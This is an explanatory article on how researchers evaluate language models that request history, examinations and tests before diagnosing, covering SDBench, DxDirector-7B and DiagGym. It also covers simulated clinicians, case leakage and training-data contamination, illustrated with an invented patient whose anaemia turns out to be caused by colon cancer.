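# Evaluating Language Models That Order Tests Before Diagnosing: Methods and Scoring

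## What a full-process diagnostic evaluation tests

A full-process diagnostic evaluation measures how well a language model can diagnose a patient when it starts with little more than the patient's complaint. The model must request everything else, including answers to questions, physical examination findings, blood tests, and scans. A second program answers those requests from a record that the model cannot see. Evaluators score the final diagnosis and often the requests that led to it. The cases come from old records or journal reports, so the diagnosis is already known and no patients take part.

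Researchers use two names for nearly the same thing. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole path from a vague complaint to a definite diagnosis "full-process clinical diagnosis". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses "sequential diagnosis", an older term from medical computing, and calls its evaluation the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench.

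### From complaint to diagnosis

Suppose a 52-year-old woman tells her doctor she has been tired and breathless for weeks. This is her chief complaint, the patient's own short statement of what is wrong, and it could have many causes, including heart failure, lung disease, an underactive thyroid, depression and anaemia (a shortage of red blood cells or of the oxygen-carrying pigment in them). The differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. Much of diagnosis involves adding diseases to that list, removing them and changing their order.

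The doctor starts with the cheapest source of information, the patient's history, by asking about the course of the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and illnesses in the family. The doctor then examines the patient by looking, listening and pressing. Next, the doctor may order laboratory tests on blood or urine, imaging such as an X-ray, or procedures that involve putting an instrument into the body. Tests take time and money, and some carry a risk, so the doctor tries to choose those that will distinguish between the remaining possible diagnoses.

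The woman is invented. Her file holds five test results:

| Test | Result | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | Anaemia with small red cells | Accounts for the tiredness and breathlessness; suggests a lack of iron |
| Ferritin (the protein that stores iron) | Very low | Confirms the lack of iron |
| ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) | Normal | Makes some heart problems less likely |
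| Chest X-ray | Normal | Makes pneumonia or fluid on the lungs less likely |
| Colonoscopy with biopsy | Adenocarcinoma of the ascending colon | Shows where she is losing blood, and why |

A blood count is a natural first test, because anaemia would account for both symptoms. She is anaemic, and her red cells are small, which usually means that the body lacks the iron to build them. The ferritin result confirms this. The iron deficiency itself needs an explanation, which a hurried doctor might miss by prescribing iron tablets and stopping here. In an adult, the cause is often blood loss from heavy periods, an ulcer, or a bowel tumour that bleeds too slowly for her to notice. The differential diagnosis now lists causes of hidden bleeding instead of causes of breathlessness, so the next test is a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel. The doctor also takes a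 biopsy, a piece of tissue that a pathologist examines under a microscope. They find an adenocarcinoma, a cancer of gland-forming cells, in the ascending colon, the part of the large bowel on the right side of the body.

The cause is now known, though scans may still follow to plan the treatment. The reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis in the source record that evaluators treat as correct, is adenocarcinoma of the ascending colon with iron-deficiency anaemia. The reasoning that leads to it doesn't use the ECG or the chest X-ray, but most doctors would still think both tests sensible for a breathless woman of 52. This is one reason why scoring a model's test requests is harder than scoring its answer.

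### What an exam question leaves out

An examiner could turn the same woman's case into a multiple-choice question by giving her age, symptoms and test results in one paragraph and listing five possible diseases. The examiner would probably have to omit the biopsy, because it reveals the diagnosis. A student who knows that a bleeding bowel tumour can cause iron deficiency will answer correctly. But the examiner has already done much of the doctor's work by choosing which tests to run, leaving out the uninformative ones and deciding that the evidence was complete.

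Nori and colleagues argue that questions of this kind can overstate a model's competence because they hide certain faults. One is premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, as a model would if it stopped at "iron-deficiency anaemia". Another is anchoring, or holding to a first idea against the evidence. A model that first suspected heart disease might respond to the normal ECG by requesting an ultrasound of the heart, then a scan of its arteries. A model may also order tests indiscriminately, finding the cancer only because a colonoscopy was among the forty tests it requested, an approach no hospital would accept. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, a co-author of SDBench who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

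Removing the five answer options does not solve this problem. Several earlier studies asked models for open answers to hard published cases, sometimes as a ranked list of ten candidate diagnoses, but still provided the whole case at once. There is also evidence that a model's skill at the last step is a poor guide to its skill at earlier ones. According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored models separately on several stages of clinical reasoning and found that they were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up the differential.

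Xu and colleagues ran into a related problem. The existing models they tested tended to diagnose immediately from a vague complaint, and the researchers had to write special prompts to make them ask for more information. This is weak evidence about the models' ability, since a habit that a prompt can change may be superficial. But it does mean that a full-process score reflects both the model and its instructions, so anyone comparing two published scores should check whether the instructions were the same.

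A drawback of the more realistic test is that one score combines several abilities. A model that misses the woman's cancer may never have requested the colonoscopy, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the result. The exam question covers less, but it isolates how well a model reads findings.

### The evaluation loop

With the invented patient, a full-process evaluation runs as follows.

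1. The evaluators give the model the opening statement, here the woman's age and sex and her words about being tired and breathless, together with instructions on what it may do next. Her test results stay in the patient file, the hidden record.
2. The model makes a request: a question, a physical examination, a laboratory test, a scan or a procedure. In SDBench it has to be specific. "Blood work" is too vague; "complete blood count" will do.
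3. The simulated clinician, usually another language model with access to the patient file, returns the finding. If the request was for a blood count, the answer is anaemia with small red cells, and it includes nothing about ferritin.
4. The model takes the answer into account and makes its next request, perhaps for ferritin. Requests and answers alternate for as long as the model chooses, unless the evaluators have set a limit.
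5. The model commits to a final diagnosis. In SDBench it can do this only once, and doing so ends the case.
6. A judge, either a person or another language model, decides whether the submitted diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. The evaluators may then score the requests as well, by their number, their price or the share of them that proved useful.

Three models might go through this loop differently. The first requests a blood count and ferritin, then submits "iron-deficiency anaemia". The second requests all five tests and submits the cancer. The third requests the blood count, ferritin and colonoscopy, and also submits the cancer. The first model's tests cost the least, but it names a consequence of the disease and misses the disease itself. The second and third score the same on accuracy. The third scores better on the number of requests, though a doctor might reasonably prefer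 the second's caution. No single number ranks all three in a way that everyone would accept, so evaluators report several.

A full-process evaluation tests when a model stops gathering information and commits to a diagnosis, a decision that exams don't require. Nori and colleagues list this among the skills needed for sequential diagnosis, along with finding the most informative next question and weighing a test's likely value against its cost and its burden on the patient. Stopping too soon lowers accuracy, and stopping too late adds to the cost of testing.

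Designs differ in how much the model knows at the start. Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each case as a vague complaint like one a real patient might make. SDBench opens with a two- or three-sentence summary in a clinician's words, which can already contain test results. For example, one summary describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, and includes lung opacities seen on imaging and his hematocrit from a blood test. SDBench therefore starts a little way into the diagnostic process, which makes the first few requests easier to choose than they would be from a bare complaint.

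They also differ in what happens between requests. In Xu and colleagues' system, the model generates a question at each step and labels who should answer it. The model itself answers questions of medical knowledge, such as "What commonly causes small red cells?" A question like "What is her ferritin level?" needs a blood sample, so the model passes it to a physician, whom a program simulates in the large-scale tests. Only questions passed to the physician add to the physician's workload and count as requests.

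### Origins in probability and decision theory

Choosing which test to order next is an old problem. Nori and colleagues trace expert-level computer systems for sequential diagnosis back to Gorry and Barnett in 1968, and cite Horvitz and colleagues (1988) for its formal treatment using probability and decision theory. Eric Horvitz also co-authored SDBench.

Systems in this tradition need two kinds of number: how common each disease is, and how often each finding occurs in people who have it. Bayes' rule then converts a finding into a revised probability:

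P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with made-up figures, that 10 in every 100 patients with the woman's blood results have bowel cancer, and that colonoscopy with biopsy detects 95 in every 100 such cancers and never gives a false positive. Of 1,000 patients like her, 100 have the cancer, and the test finds 95 of them and misses 5. The 900 without cancer all get a clear result, so 5 of the 905 patients with clear results have cancer, or about 0.6%. The test therefore changes her probability of cancer from 10% to either 100% or about 0.6%, and the right treatment is completely different in the two cases. A chest X-ray at this stage would leave the probability close to 10% whatever it showed.

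A system that follows decision theory calculates how much each test's possible results would improve the choice of treatment on average, then subtracts the money, delay and risk involved. It orders the test with the largest surplus and stops when no remaining test has one. This gives exact definitions of "a good next request" and "enough evidence". Evaluations of language models score the requests afterwards by rougher standards, because nobody has reliable probabilities for every finding in every disease.

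That gap in the data also held back the older systems. Researchers built expert-level programs for fields such as pathology and trauma care, but each one needed specialists to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases, and few hospitals used them. A language model learns many such associations, though imprecisely, from its training text, so the same model can be used for any complaint without anyone first building a table of probabilities. It may not combine those associations correctly, so it needs testing.

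Researchers first tested language models on multiple-choice medical questions, until scores neared the maximum. Li and colleagues (2024) then tested whether models could gather missing information, but only by questioning the patient, and in short cases from licensing exams. The two 2025 evaluations also had models order tests. The format has since spread. 冯 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, describes MIRA, a system from Jakob Kather's group at Heidelberg University Hospital that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA questions a simulated patient and then chooses among more than 85,000 options for tests and treatment. Its developers evaluated it on more than 500 emergency cases.

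### The DxDirector-7B study and SDBench

In the DxDirector-7B study, which appeared in August 2025, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University Third Hospital tested their own language model and a range of others. DxDirector-7B is a small model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained to direct the diagnosis while physicians carry out its requests. The 26,018 public test cases came from four sources: 344 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 22,901 rare-disease cases from published case reports, 1,500 real cases from a benchmark that covers many hospital departments, and 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, some of which ask about treatment or prevention. Another 160 inpatient cases came from a hospital in China. The study scores the accuracy of the answer, the number of requests and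 the share of requests that proved useful. On the hospital cases, it also scores from 0 to 10 how closely a model's diagnosis agrees with a specialist's. Rare diseases make up 88% of the public cases, so the total of 26,018 conveys little about ordinary medicine, and the separate results for each source are more informative.

Microsoft announced SDBench on 30 June 2025 in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), and the journal version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The benchmark contains 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons aloud through a puzzling real case before a pathologist reveals the answer. It scores accuracy and the estimated cost of the workup. Microsoft introduced it alongside its own diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one language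 model plays a panel of five doctors. All 304 patients were seriously ill with something hard to identify. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that, without healthy people or mild illnesses, the benchmark cannot measure false alarms, so a model that suspects rare disease in everyone is penalised only through the cost of its tests. *SDBench*, the project's web page (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), describes a second set of more typical cases, taken from de-identified hospital records and added for the journal version, along with five synthetic cases that anyone can use without a licence.

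The two evaluations are not fully independent. Both draw on the same journal's case conferences, over periods that overlap from 2017 to 2024, so many of the same patients probably appear in both. A model that does well on those cases in one evaluation will probably do well on them in the other. In each evaluation, the group that designed the test also entered its own system.

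## Turning case records into step-by-step cases

Doctors who write up a case already know the diagnosis. They choose which findings to include, arrange them in an order that makes sense in hindsight, and often name the disease in the title. To build an interactive case, evaluators have to undo this by separating what the patient could have said at the first visit from what the doctors found out later.

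### From case report to patient file

Xu and colleagues automated the conversion with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For each case, GPT-4o first extracts the clinical facts, including the patient's background, symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and test results. It then rewrites the medical description as the kind of vague complaint a patient might make. Both prompts include worked examples that medical experts selected. For the exam questions, the researchers also replaced the multiple-choice format with an open question.

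The result is a triplet, a set of three texts. For the invented woman with bowel cancer, it would look like this:

- Question: "What disease might this patient have?"
- Complaint: "I've been tired and out of breath for weeks."
- Patient file: her history and her five test results.

A mistake in the conversion can make a case impossible to solve. If GPT-4o omits the biopsy, the model being tested can't uncover the cancer with any sequence of requests, and it loses a point because of a faulty file. Xu and colleagues asked medical experts to read random samples of the cases they had converted for training, and used the feedback to improve their prompts. They don't describe a similar review of the 26,018 test cases. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 fill in a structured file for each patient and then checked every file by hand.

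Checking every file is practical for a few hundred cases. For a larger set, evaluators can check a random sample. If 1% of the files were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%.

### How much the opening gives away

A language model that has read the whole record tends to include later facts in earlier passages. When Xu and colleagues prepared their training data, they noticed that a model writing the reasoning for all the steps at once mentioned findings that would not have been available yet, so they generated the reasoning in a separate pass.

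Some of their test complaints seem to have the same fault. In one printed example, a 57-year-old woman has a painless bump on her lower lip, and the complaint adds that the bump has already been removed and has not come back. Nobody seeking a diagnosis could know this, and it makes cancer less likely. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, cited the successful removal as support for a benign diagnosis.

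Two other examples are less clear-cut. A woman with weak legs mentions that her sons have genetic problems, and the reference diagnosis is an inherited muscular dystrophy. A man with headaches volunteers that he recently emigrated from Mexico, and the reference diagnosis is neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection of the brain that is more common there. Real patients sometimes say such things unprompted, but a doctor often has to ask, and a full-process evaluation is supposed to test whether the model asks.

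The comparison in the headache case may also be unfair. GPT-4o and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, refer in their replies to urgent treatment after a scan, but no such treatment appears in the printed complaint or in the simulated physician's answers up to that point. These two models may have received a longer complaint than the printed one, in which case the models did not all take the same test. Evaluators can settle such doubts by saving the exact opening text each model received.

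The opening summaries in Nori and colleagues' cases can reveal failed treatments as well as test results. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms have persisted despite antimicrobial drugs. That already makes an ordinary throat infection less likely. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with an even fuller account that includes both the complaint and the history of the present illness.

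With the invented woman, a few extra words remove much of the work:

| Opening | What the model still has to find out |
|---|---|
| She is tired and breathless | Almost everything: the cause could lie in the heart, lungs, thyroid, blood or mood |
| She is tired and breathless, and has anaemia with small red cells | Whether she lacks iron, and why |
| She is tired and breathless, has iron-deficiency anaemia, and iron tablets have not helped | Where she is losing blood, or why she cannot absorb iron |
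| She was tired and breathless until surgeons removed part of her bowel | Which bowel disease she had |

Evaluators can measure how much the opening of a case reveals by having each model diagnose from the opening alone. Nori and colleagues tested their own system this way in a setting called Instant Answer. A model that scores well without requesting more information has found strong clues in the opening, remembered the case or guessed well. The increase from this score to the full evaluation score shows how much the requests contributed.

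Some evaluators release findings on a fixed schedule instead. In *VeriDx* (2026), which uses 188 difficult lung cases, the model receives only the evidence available up to each clinical stage. The researchers checked whether the early summaries revealed the diagnosis or later findings, then revised or dropped the cases that did. This method tightly controls what information the model has, but the model no longer chooses its tests.

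### What each source does to the score

A model's accuracy can vary widely depending on where the cases come from. DxDirector-7B got about 36% of rare-disease cases right and 63% of hospital cases.

| Source | Cases | Patients | Main effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences | 344 in the DxDirector-7B study, 304 in SDBench | Seriously ill people with puzzling diseases | Lowers it, and favours models that suspect unusual diseases |
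| RareArena | 22,901 | People with rare diseases, from published case reports | Lowers it; "something common" is never the answer |
| ClinicalBench | 1,500 | Hospital patients with 150 diseases between them | Closer to hospital work, but depends on how the builders sampled |
| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | Mostly fictional patients | Tidy files with few distractions; many models have trained on such questions |
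| MIMIC-IV | Varies by study | Real hospital patients, from de-identified records | Crowded files that reflect what the hospital's doctors ordered |

Editors choose conference cases because they are hard and instructive, and published case reports have a similar slant. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), which draws 1,089 cases from such reports, acknowledges that they contain more uncommon presentations than routine records do. Low accuracy on these cases therefore doesn't show how often a model would be wrong in a family doctor's surgery, and neither does high accuracy, because none of these patients is healthy.

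Suppose 100 tired people visit a family doctor and two of them have cancer. A model that always answers "cancer" is right twice and wrongly tells 98 people they have cancer. On 100 published cases in which tiredness turned out to be cancer, the same model gets a perfect score. The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model calls ill. SDBench includes no healthy people, so it cannot be used to calculate this rate. To measure false alarms, evaluators must add patients whose tests found nothing serious. They will usually have to take these patients from clinic records, since journals seldom publish such cases.

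*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes two versions of RareArena. In the screening version, which has 49,760 cases, the text stops before any diagnostic test, such as a genome sequence. In the confirmation version, it stops just before the final diagnosis. Xu and colleagues used the confirmation version. It suits a full-process evaluation because a model can reach the answer only if the decisive test is in the file. The drawback is that one test result may almost identify the disease. For example, the file on the woman with weak legs records which parts of a gene her sons lack, so a model that asks about her family history needs little further reasoning.

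Hospital records avoid the selection that comes with publishing, but they contain results only for tests that somebody ordered. The invented woman's file has no thyroid result. An underactive thyroid is a reasonable suspicion in a tired woman of 52, so a good model may well ask for a thyroid test, and evaluators need a rule for what the simulated clinician says then. Which results are missing also depends on what the original doctors suspected. If they suspected a heart problem first, the file will contain many heart test results, and a model that reasons as they did will get more of the results it asks for.

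MIMIC-IV files are much fuller than the invented one. In a set of 863 MIMIC-IV cases, Qiu and colleagues count an average of about 28 laboratory results, nine physical examinations, two microbiology results and two scans per patient. Each case covers a different disease, which is not how real admissions are distributed, so sampling genuine hospital records for variety can produce an unrealistic mix. ClinicalBench averages ten cases per disease. Xu and colleagues consider it representative of routine practice, but that average alone can't confirm this, because a hospital sees some diseases hundreds of times more often than others.

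Exam questions pose different difficulties. They include few irrelevant facts, so nearly anything a model requests from the file will be relevant. Questions about treatment or prevention have no diagnosis to find, and others depend on their answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models with and without answer options on 2,576 exam-style questions, including the 1,273 that Xu and colleagues used. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. Some of that drop reflects what the models don't know, but some may come from questions that have several defensible answers until the options narrow them to one. To avoid such problems in one of its test sets, *MeDxAgent* (2026) kept only diagnostic cases with enough clinical detail and removed questions about treatment or general knowledge.

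### Cases the model has already read

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test cases or text closely based on them. A contaminated model may recognise a patient instead of working out what is wrong. Reducing a case to a vague complaint makes it harder to recognise at first, but each answer from the patient file restores part of the original, so the case may become recognisable again after a few requests.

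Before teaching DxDirector-7B to direct a diagnosis, Xu and colleagues trained it on 5 million full medical papers and 16.1 million abstracts from PubMed and PubMed Central. The rare-disease cases they tested it on, from RareArena, also come from PubMed Central. The training data therefore probably included many of these cases with the diagnosis attached, and the researchers describe no step to remove them. The commercial models they compared it with may have been trained on the same papers, so it is hard to say which models benefited more.

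ClinicalBench's builders presented it as free of such problems, according to *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026). That may have been true when they assembled it, but they have since put it on a public website, where anyone collecting training data can find it.

#### The newest cases as a check

Nori and colleagues split their 304 conference cases by date. They developed their diagnostic system on the 248 older cases and kept the 56 newest, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the development team until the methods were final. The system did about as well on the hidden cases as on the older ones, and it still outperformed ordinary models.

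This is good evidence that the team had not fitted its prompts to particular patients. Memory is also unlikely to account for most of the score, since accuracy should then have dropped sharply on cases the models had never seen. The check could still miss smaller effects. At around 80% accuracy, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 percentage points between a set of 56 cases and one of 248. The newer cases may also have been easier, which would hide a drop in accuracy.

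The models may also have seen some of the 56 cases in training. A caption in the paper describes the cases as provably outside the training data, but the main text claims only that most were published after the models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. The journal's paywall makes training on the cases less likely, though Nori and colleagues accept that it could have happened anyway. Models released in 2026 could have trained on articles from 2024 and 2025, so anyone running SDBench on them needs newer cases for this check.

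#### How large the effect may be

The simplest way to test whether a model has memorised medical text is to give it part of a document and see whether it continues word for word. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the title and first sentence of published case reports and asked for the second sentence. The researchers read the tenth of the attempts closest to the originals and found no exact match, although the reports were published before the models' training cutoffs. *EarlyDx* (2026) gave models half of a MIMIC radiology report and asked for the rest. An open model showed no sign of recall. Two commercial models occasionally matched up to twelve tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, which standard phrases in such reports could explain.

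These results are only mildly reassuring, because a model can gain from contamination by linking a set of findings to a diagnosis without remembering a single sentence. *EarlyDx* acknowledges that no test based only on a model's output can rule this out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal used a looser test that may be better at detecting memorized questions. They showed each model only the answer options of an exam question and asked it to write the question, then had another language model judge whether the result matched the original. The two strongest models rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest rebuilt about 9%. When the twelve models had to answer without seeing the options, they scored on average 14.5 points higher on the questions they could rebuild than on those they couldn't.

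Familiarity is only one explanation for that gap. Distinctive answer options can reveal what the question was, and easy questions may be easier both to rebuild and to answer. Even if memorization explained the whole gap, a model that had memorized a quarter of the questions would gain only about 3.6 points overall (0.25 × 14.5). Most of the correct multiple-choice answers were to questions the models could not rebuild.

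A comparison by date gives a difference of similar size. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical forums, where patients or doctors ask for advice. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their cutoff than on the full set, and the largest drop was about 4 points. The full set includes the newer cases, so the gap between old and new cases must be somewhat wider. On cases from January 2026 alone, six models scored between 1 and 7 points below their overall results.

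Here too, contamination may not be the only cause of the drop, because medical knowledge also goes out of date. All six models improved on the January cases when the researchers let them look up medical literature. Looking up general literature wouldn't restore a memorised answer, so part of the drop probably came from outdated knowledge. *LiveClin* (2026), which has 1,407 clinical cases, is another test designed to stay ahead of training data.

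A few points could easily reverse a narrow lead between two models, particularly if one developer trained on more medical literature than the other, but they could not explain a lead of 30 points.

#### Training and testing on one exam collection

Xu and colleagues also tuned DxDirector-7B on 10,178 rewritten exam cases from MedQA, which also supplied the 1,273 exam questions in their test. These counts match MedQA's official training and test sets, so the same question should not appear in both.

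Even so, DxDirector-7B had an advantage on the exam cases. It was trained on questions in the same style and about the same range of diseases, which GPT-4o had turned into vague complaints just as it did for the test. The competing models had only a prompt explaining the task. DxDirector-7B's lead therefore reflects both better diagnosis and training for this particular test. The training probably also helped on the other three public sets, because GPT-4o wrote those complaints too, but their diseases and source style were less like those in the training questions.

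Near-duplicates would make the problem worse, because a tuned model might have memorized the original patient if an examiner reused the case with a few details changed. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), models tuned on medical exam questions could reproduce 14% to 21% of the answer options that researchers had removed. Xu and colleagues could have addressed both concerns by searching for near-duplicates and tuning a competing open model on the same 10,178 cases. If that model had caught up, practice on those cases would have been the better explanation for the lead.

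### Accepting or rejecting a case

Before a case enters the evaluation, a reviewer with the original report at hand can work through these questions:

1. Does the case ask for a diagnosis? Reject questions about treatment, prevention or general knowledge.
2. Can the model reach the reference diagnosis from the file? The decisive finding must be there, and the file must agree with the original report.
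3. Is there one clear reference diagnosis? In *MeDxAgent*, 546 of 4,421 cases have more than one. Keep such a case only if the judge has instructions on which answers to accept.
4. Could the patient, or a doctor at the first meeting, have known everything in the opening? Remove test results, treatments and later events.
5. Does any finding or image caption state the conclusion? In *MedReaMM* (2026), three medical students looked for named diagnoses, captions that interpret the image, and images taken after the diagnosis. The researchers removed any case that at least two of the students flagged.
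6. Do several models find the answer from the opening alone? Look for a leak or a sign of contamination, and fix or reject the case if there is one. Keep it if the disease is simply easy to recognise, because removing every easy case would make the set artificially hard.
7. Did the case appear after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison? If it didn't, keep it in a separate group and report that group's score separately.
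8. Is it a duplicate, or close to one, of a case that anyone used for tuning a model or adjusting prompts? Reject it if so.

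## Simulating the clinician who reports test results

In a small study, a doctor could read each of the tested model's requests and look up the result in the patient file. Nobody could do that by hand for tens of thousands of cases, so evaluators use a language model, called the simulated clinician. Mistakes by either model affect the tested model's score, and a published accuracy figure doesn't show which one caused a wrong diagnosis.

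### Answering one request

When a model makes a request about the invented woman, the simulated clinician has four jobs:

1. Match the request to the file. "CBC", "full blood count" and "haemoglobin and red cell size" all point to the same entry. A plain text search would miss some of these, which is why evaluators use a language model.
2. Release only what the model requested.
3. Refuse vague orders. If "run some blood tests" worked, one sentence would open half the file.
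4. Report without interpreting. The reply gives the ferritin level, and the model has to work out that she lacks iron.

SDBench's simulated clinician, called the Gatekeeper, is OpenAI's o4-mini. Physicians devised its rules, which add two restrictions to the list above. The Gatekeeper withholds scans until the model orders them, and it withholds any pathognomonic finding, meaning one that proves a particular disease, until the model requests the exact test that would reveal it. In the woman's case, the Gatekeeper should reveal the adenocarcinoma only if the model orders a colonoscopy with biopsy, not if it asks "Is there any sign of cancer?"

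Under looser rules, a simulated physician can report results of tests that nobody ordered, as transcripts printed by Xu and colleagues show. Their simulated physician is GPT-4o. In the case of the woman with a bump on her lip, DxDirector-7B asked which tissue findings "could indicate a particular type of lesion", although nobody had ordered a biopsy. The simulated physician replied with three microscope findings that together point almost unmistakably to the reference diagnosis, a schwannoma, which is a benign tumour of the nerve sheath. In the headache case, the model asked for the CT scan and also received the result of a later MRI.

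Later in the headache transcript, DxDirector-7B cites pathology findings of a tapeworm larva, which appear in none of the simulated physician's replies. The model may have made them up, or text from the file may have reached it without passing through those replies. An evaluator can catch either problem by checking every finding a model cites against the replies it received.

A simulated clinician can also report too little. In AgentClinic, Schmidgall and colleagues asked three clinicians to rate 20 complete dialogues. They gave the program that reports test results an average of 6.3 out of 10 for accuracy and realism. One comment was that a request for a blood count had returned only two of its values. If the invented woman's blood count came back without the size of her red cells, the model would lose its main clue to iron deficiency.

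Designers must also decide how much of the record to give the simulated clinician. The Gatekeeper has the whole case, including the diagnosis. AgentClinic splits the job between a simulated patient, which has the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis, and a "measurement agent", which has the test results. A program without the diagnosis can't reveal it, but it also can't invent results that fit the disease when the file has gaps. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest replacing the measurement agent with a database to prevent invented values. A compromise would be to have a language model pick the right entry and an ordinary program copy it word for word.

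### A thyroid test that is missing from the file

A model that suspects an underactive thyroid might order a test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), whose result is missing from the woman's file. TSH rises when the thyroid produces too little hormone. Evaluators have tried four ways of answering such a request.

#### Saying "not available"

When the case record doesn't contain the answer to a question, the simplest reply is to say so. Xu and colleagues' simulated physician often replies "Not mentioned in the provided information". In the headache case, GPT-4o got this reply to six of its eight questions before diagnosing a brain tumour. One of the six was whether the man had had any seizures, which a real patient could have answered.

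Nori and colleagues also began by answering "Not Available" when the published case lacked a requested detail. In pilot studies, a significant fraction of requests were for such details. The physicians and models making them could tell from the reply that the request would not lead to the diagnosis, which discouraged reasonable alternative lines of thought.

A made-up example shows how strong this hint can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 files on tired women concern an underactive thyroid, and that 99 of those contain a TSH result because the diagnosis depends on it. Of the 900 files on other diseases, 270 contain one and 630 don't. If the model requests a woman's TSH and the reply is "not available", her file is one of the 631 without a result, only one of which concerns an underactive thyroid. Her probability of having the condition falls from 10% to under 0.2% without a blood test. Telling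 the model to ignore missing results wouldn't solve this, because they carry information.

The reply has advantages, though. It never gives false information, every model gets the same answer, and anyone with the file can check it.

#### Inventing a consistent result

Nori and colleagues switched to invented findings. When the case lacks the requested test, the Gatekeeper writes what the test would probably have shown, keeping it consistent with the rest of the case and giving no sign that it is synthetic. For the woman, it might reply that her TSH is 2.1 milliunits per litre, which is normal. The model being tested then rules out a thyroid problem, as it would after a real test.

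A thyroid result is easy to invent because her bowel cancer has little to do with her thyroid. But suppose the model orders an abdominal CT scan, which the file also lacks. CT scans show some bowel tumours and miss others. If the Gatekeeper reports a thickened bowel wall, the model gets close to the answer without a colonoscopy. If it reports a normal scan, the model may move away from the right diagnosis. There is no way to know which reply is correct because she never had the scan. Invented results therefore affect the score most when they are hardest to check.

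The Gatekeeper has the diagnosis, so the results it invents for other diseases may also be normal too often. Real patients have unrelated abnormalities, and a mildly raised TSH is common enough in women of her age that a doctor often has to decide whether it explains the symptoms. Unless the evaluators store each invented result, two models may get different TSH values for the same woman, or one model may get a normal TSH followed by another thyroid result that contradicts it.

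#### Generating results with a trained model

Qiu and colleagues, in their October 2025 paper, trained a model specifically to produce test results. They call this virtual clinical environment DiagGym, and they built it in four steps:

1. They took hospital records from MIMIC-IV and divided each into a profile (complaint, history and final diagnosis) and a list of examination results in time order.
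2. They removed patients without a recorded physical examination. They also removed patients whose diagnosis already appeared in their medical history, since few of their tests would have been diagnostic. This left 118,478 records.
3. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 114,239 of the records to predict each result from the profile and all earlier results.
4. In use, DiagGym receives the profile, the results so far and the new request, and writes the result as text.

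In effect, the model learns the probability

P(result | requested test, earlier results, patient profile)

and draws a result from it. Asked for the woman's TSH, it would usually return a normal value and occasionally a raised one, roughly as often as its training records suggest for patients like her.

Qiu and colleagues compared DiagGym with general models given only a prompt. Each model wrote a full sequence of results for each patient, and a judge decided whether the sequence was free of contradictions. GPT-4o judged the sequences for 863 patients, and three physicians, each with more than ten years' experience, judged those for a random sample of 100.

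| Program writing the results | Consistent according to GPT-4o | Consistent according to most of the physicians |
|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 96.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 89.9% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.8% | 54% |

GPT-4o and the physicians agree about DiagGym but disagree sharply about the other simulators. GPT-4o ranked Qwen2.5-72B second, while the physicians ranked it last. An evaluator who relied on an automated judge would therefore have accepted a simulator whose results contradict each other or medical common sense for more than half of the patients.

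This is also relevant to SDBench, where a prompted general model, the Gatekeeper, invents results missing from the published case. However, the prompted models in the comparison had a harder task. They had to write a whole workup of about 41 results per patient, so one contradiction could spoil a case, while the Gatekeeper has the full published case and fills in only the gaps.

The researchers also checked whether the simulated results varied as much as those of real patients. On their measure of spread, real results scored 5.31, DiagGym's 4.65 and Qwen2.5-72B's only 1.21, so Qwen2.5-72B gave different patients much the same values. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so this is weaker evidence than the physicians' ratings.

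DiagGym may simulate the invented woman's test results poorly. It was trained on records from emergency and intensive care, where severe illness can temporarily disturb thyroid results, so it could report an odd TSH for an outpatient. The records also cover only physical examinations, laboratory tests, microbiology and radiology. Colonoscopy fits none of these categories, so DiagGym would have had little or no training in producing the result that decides her case.

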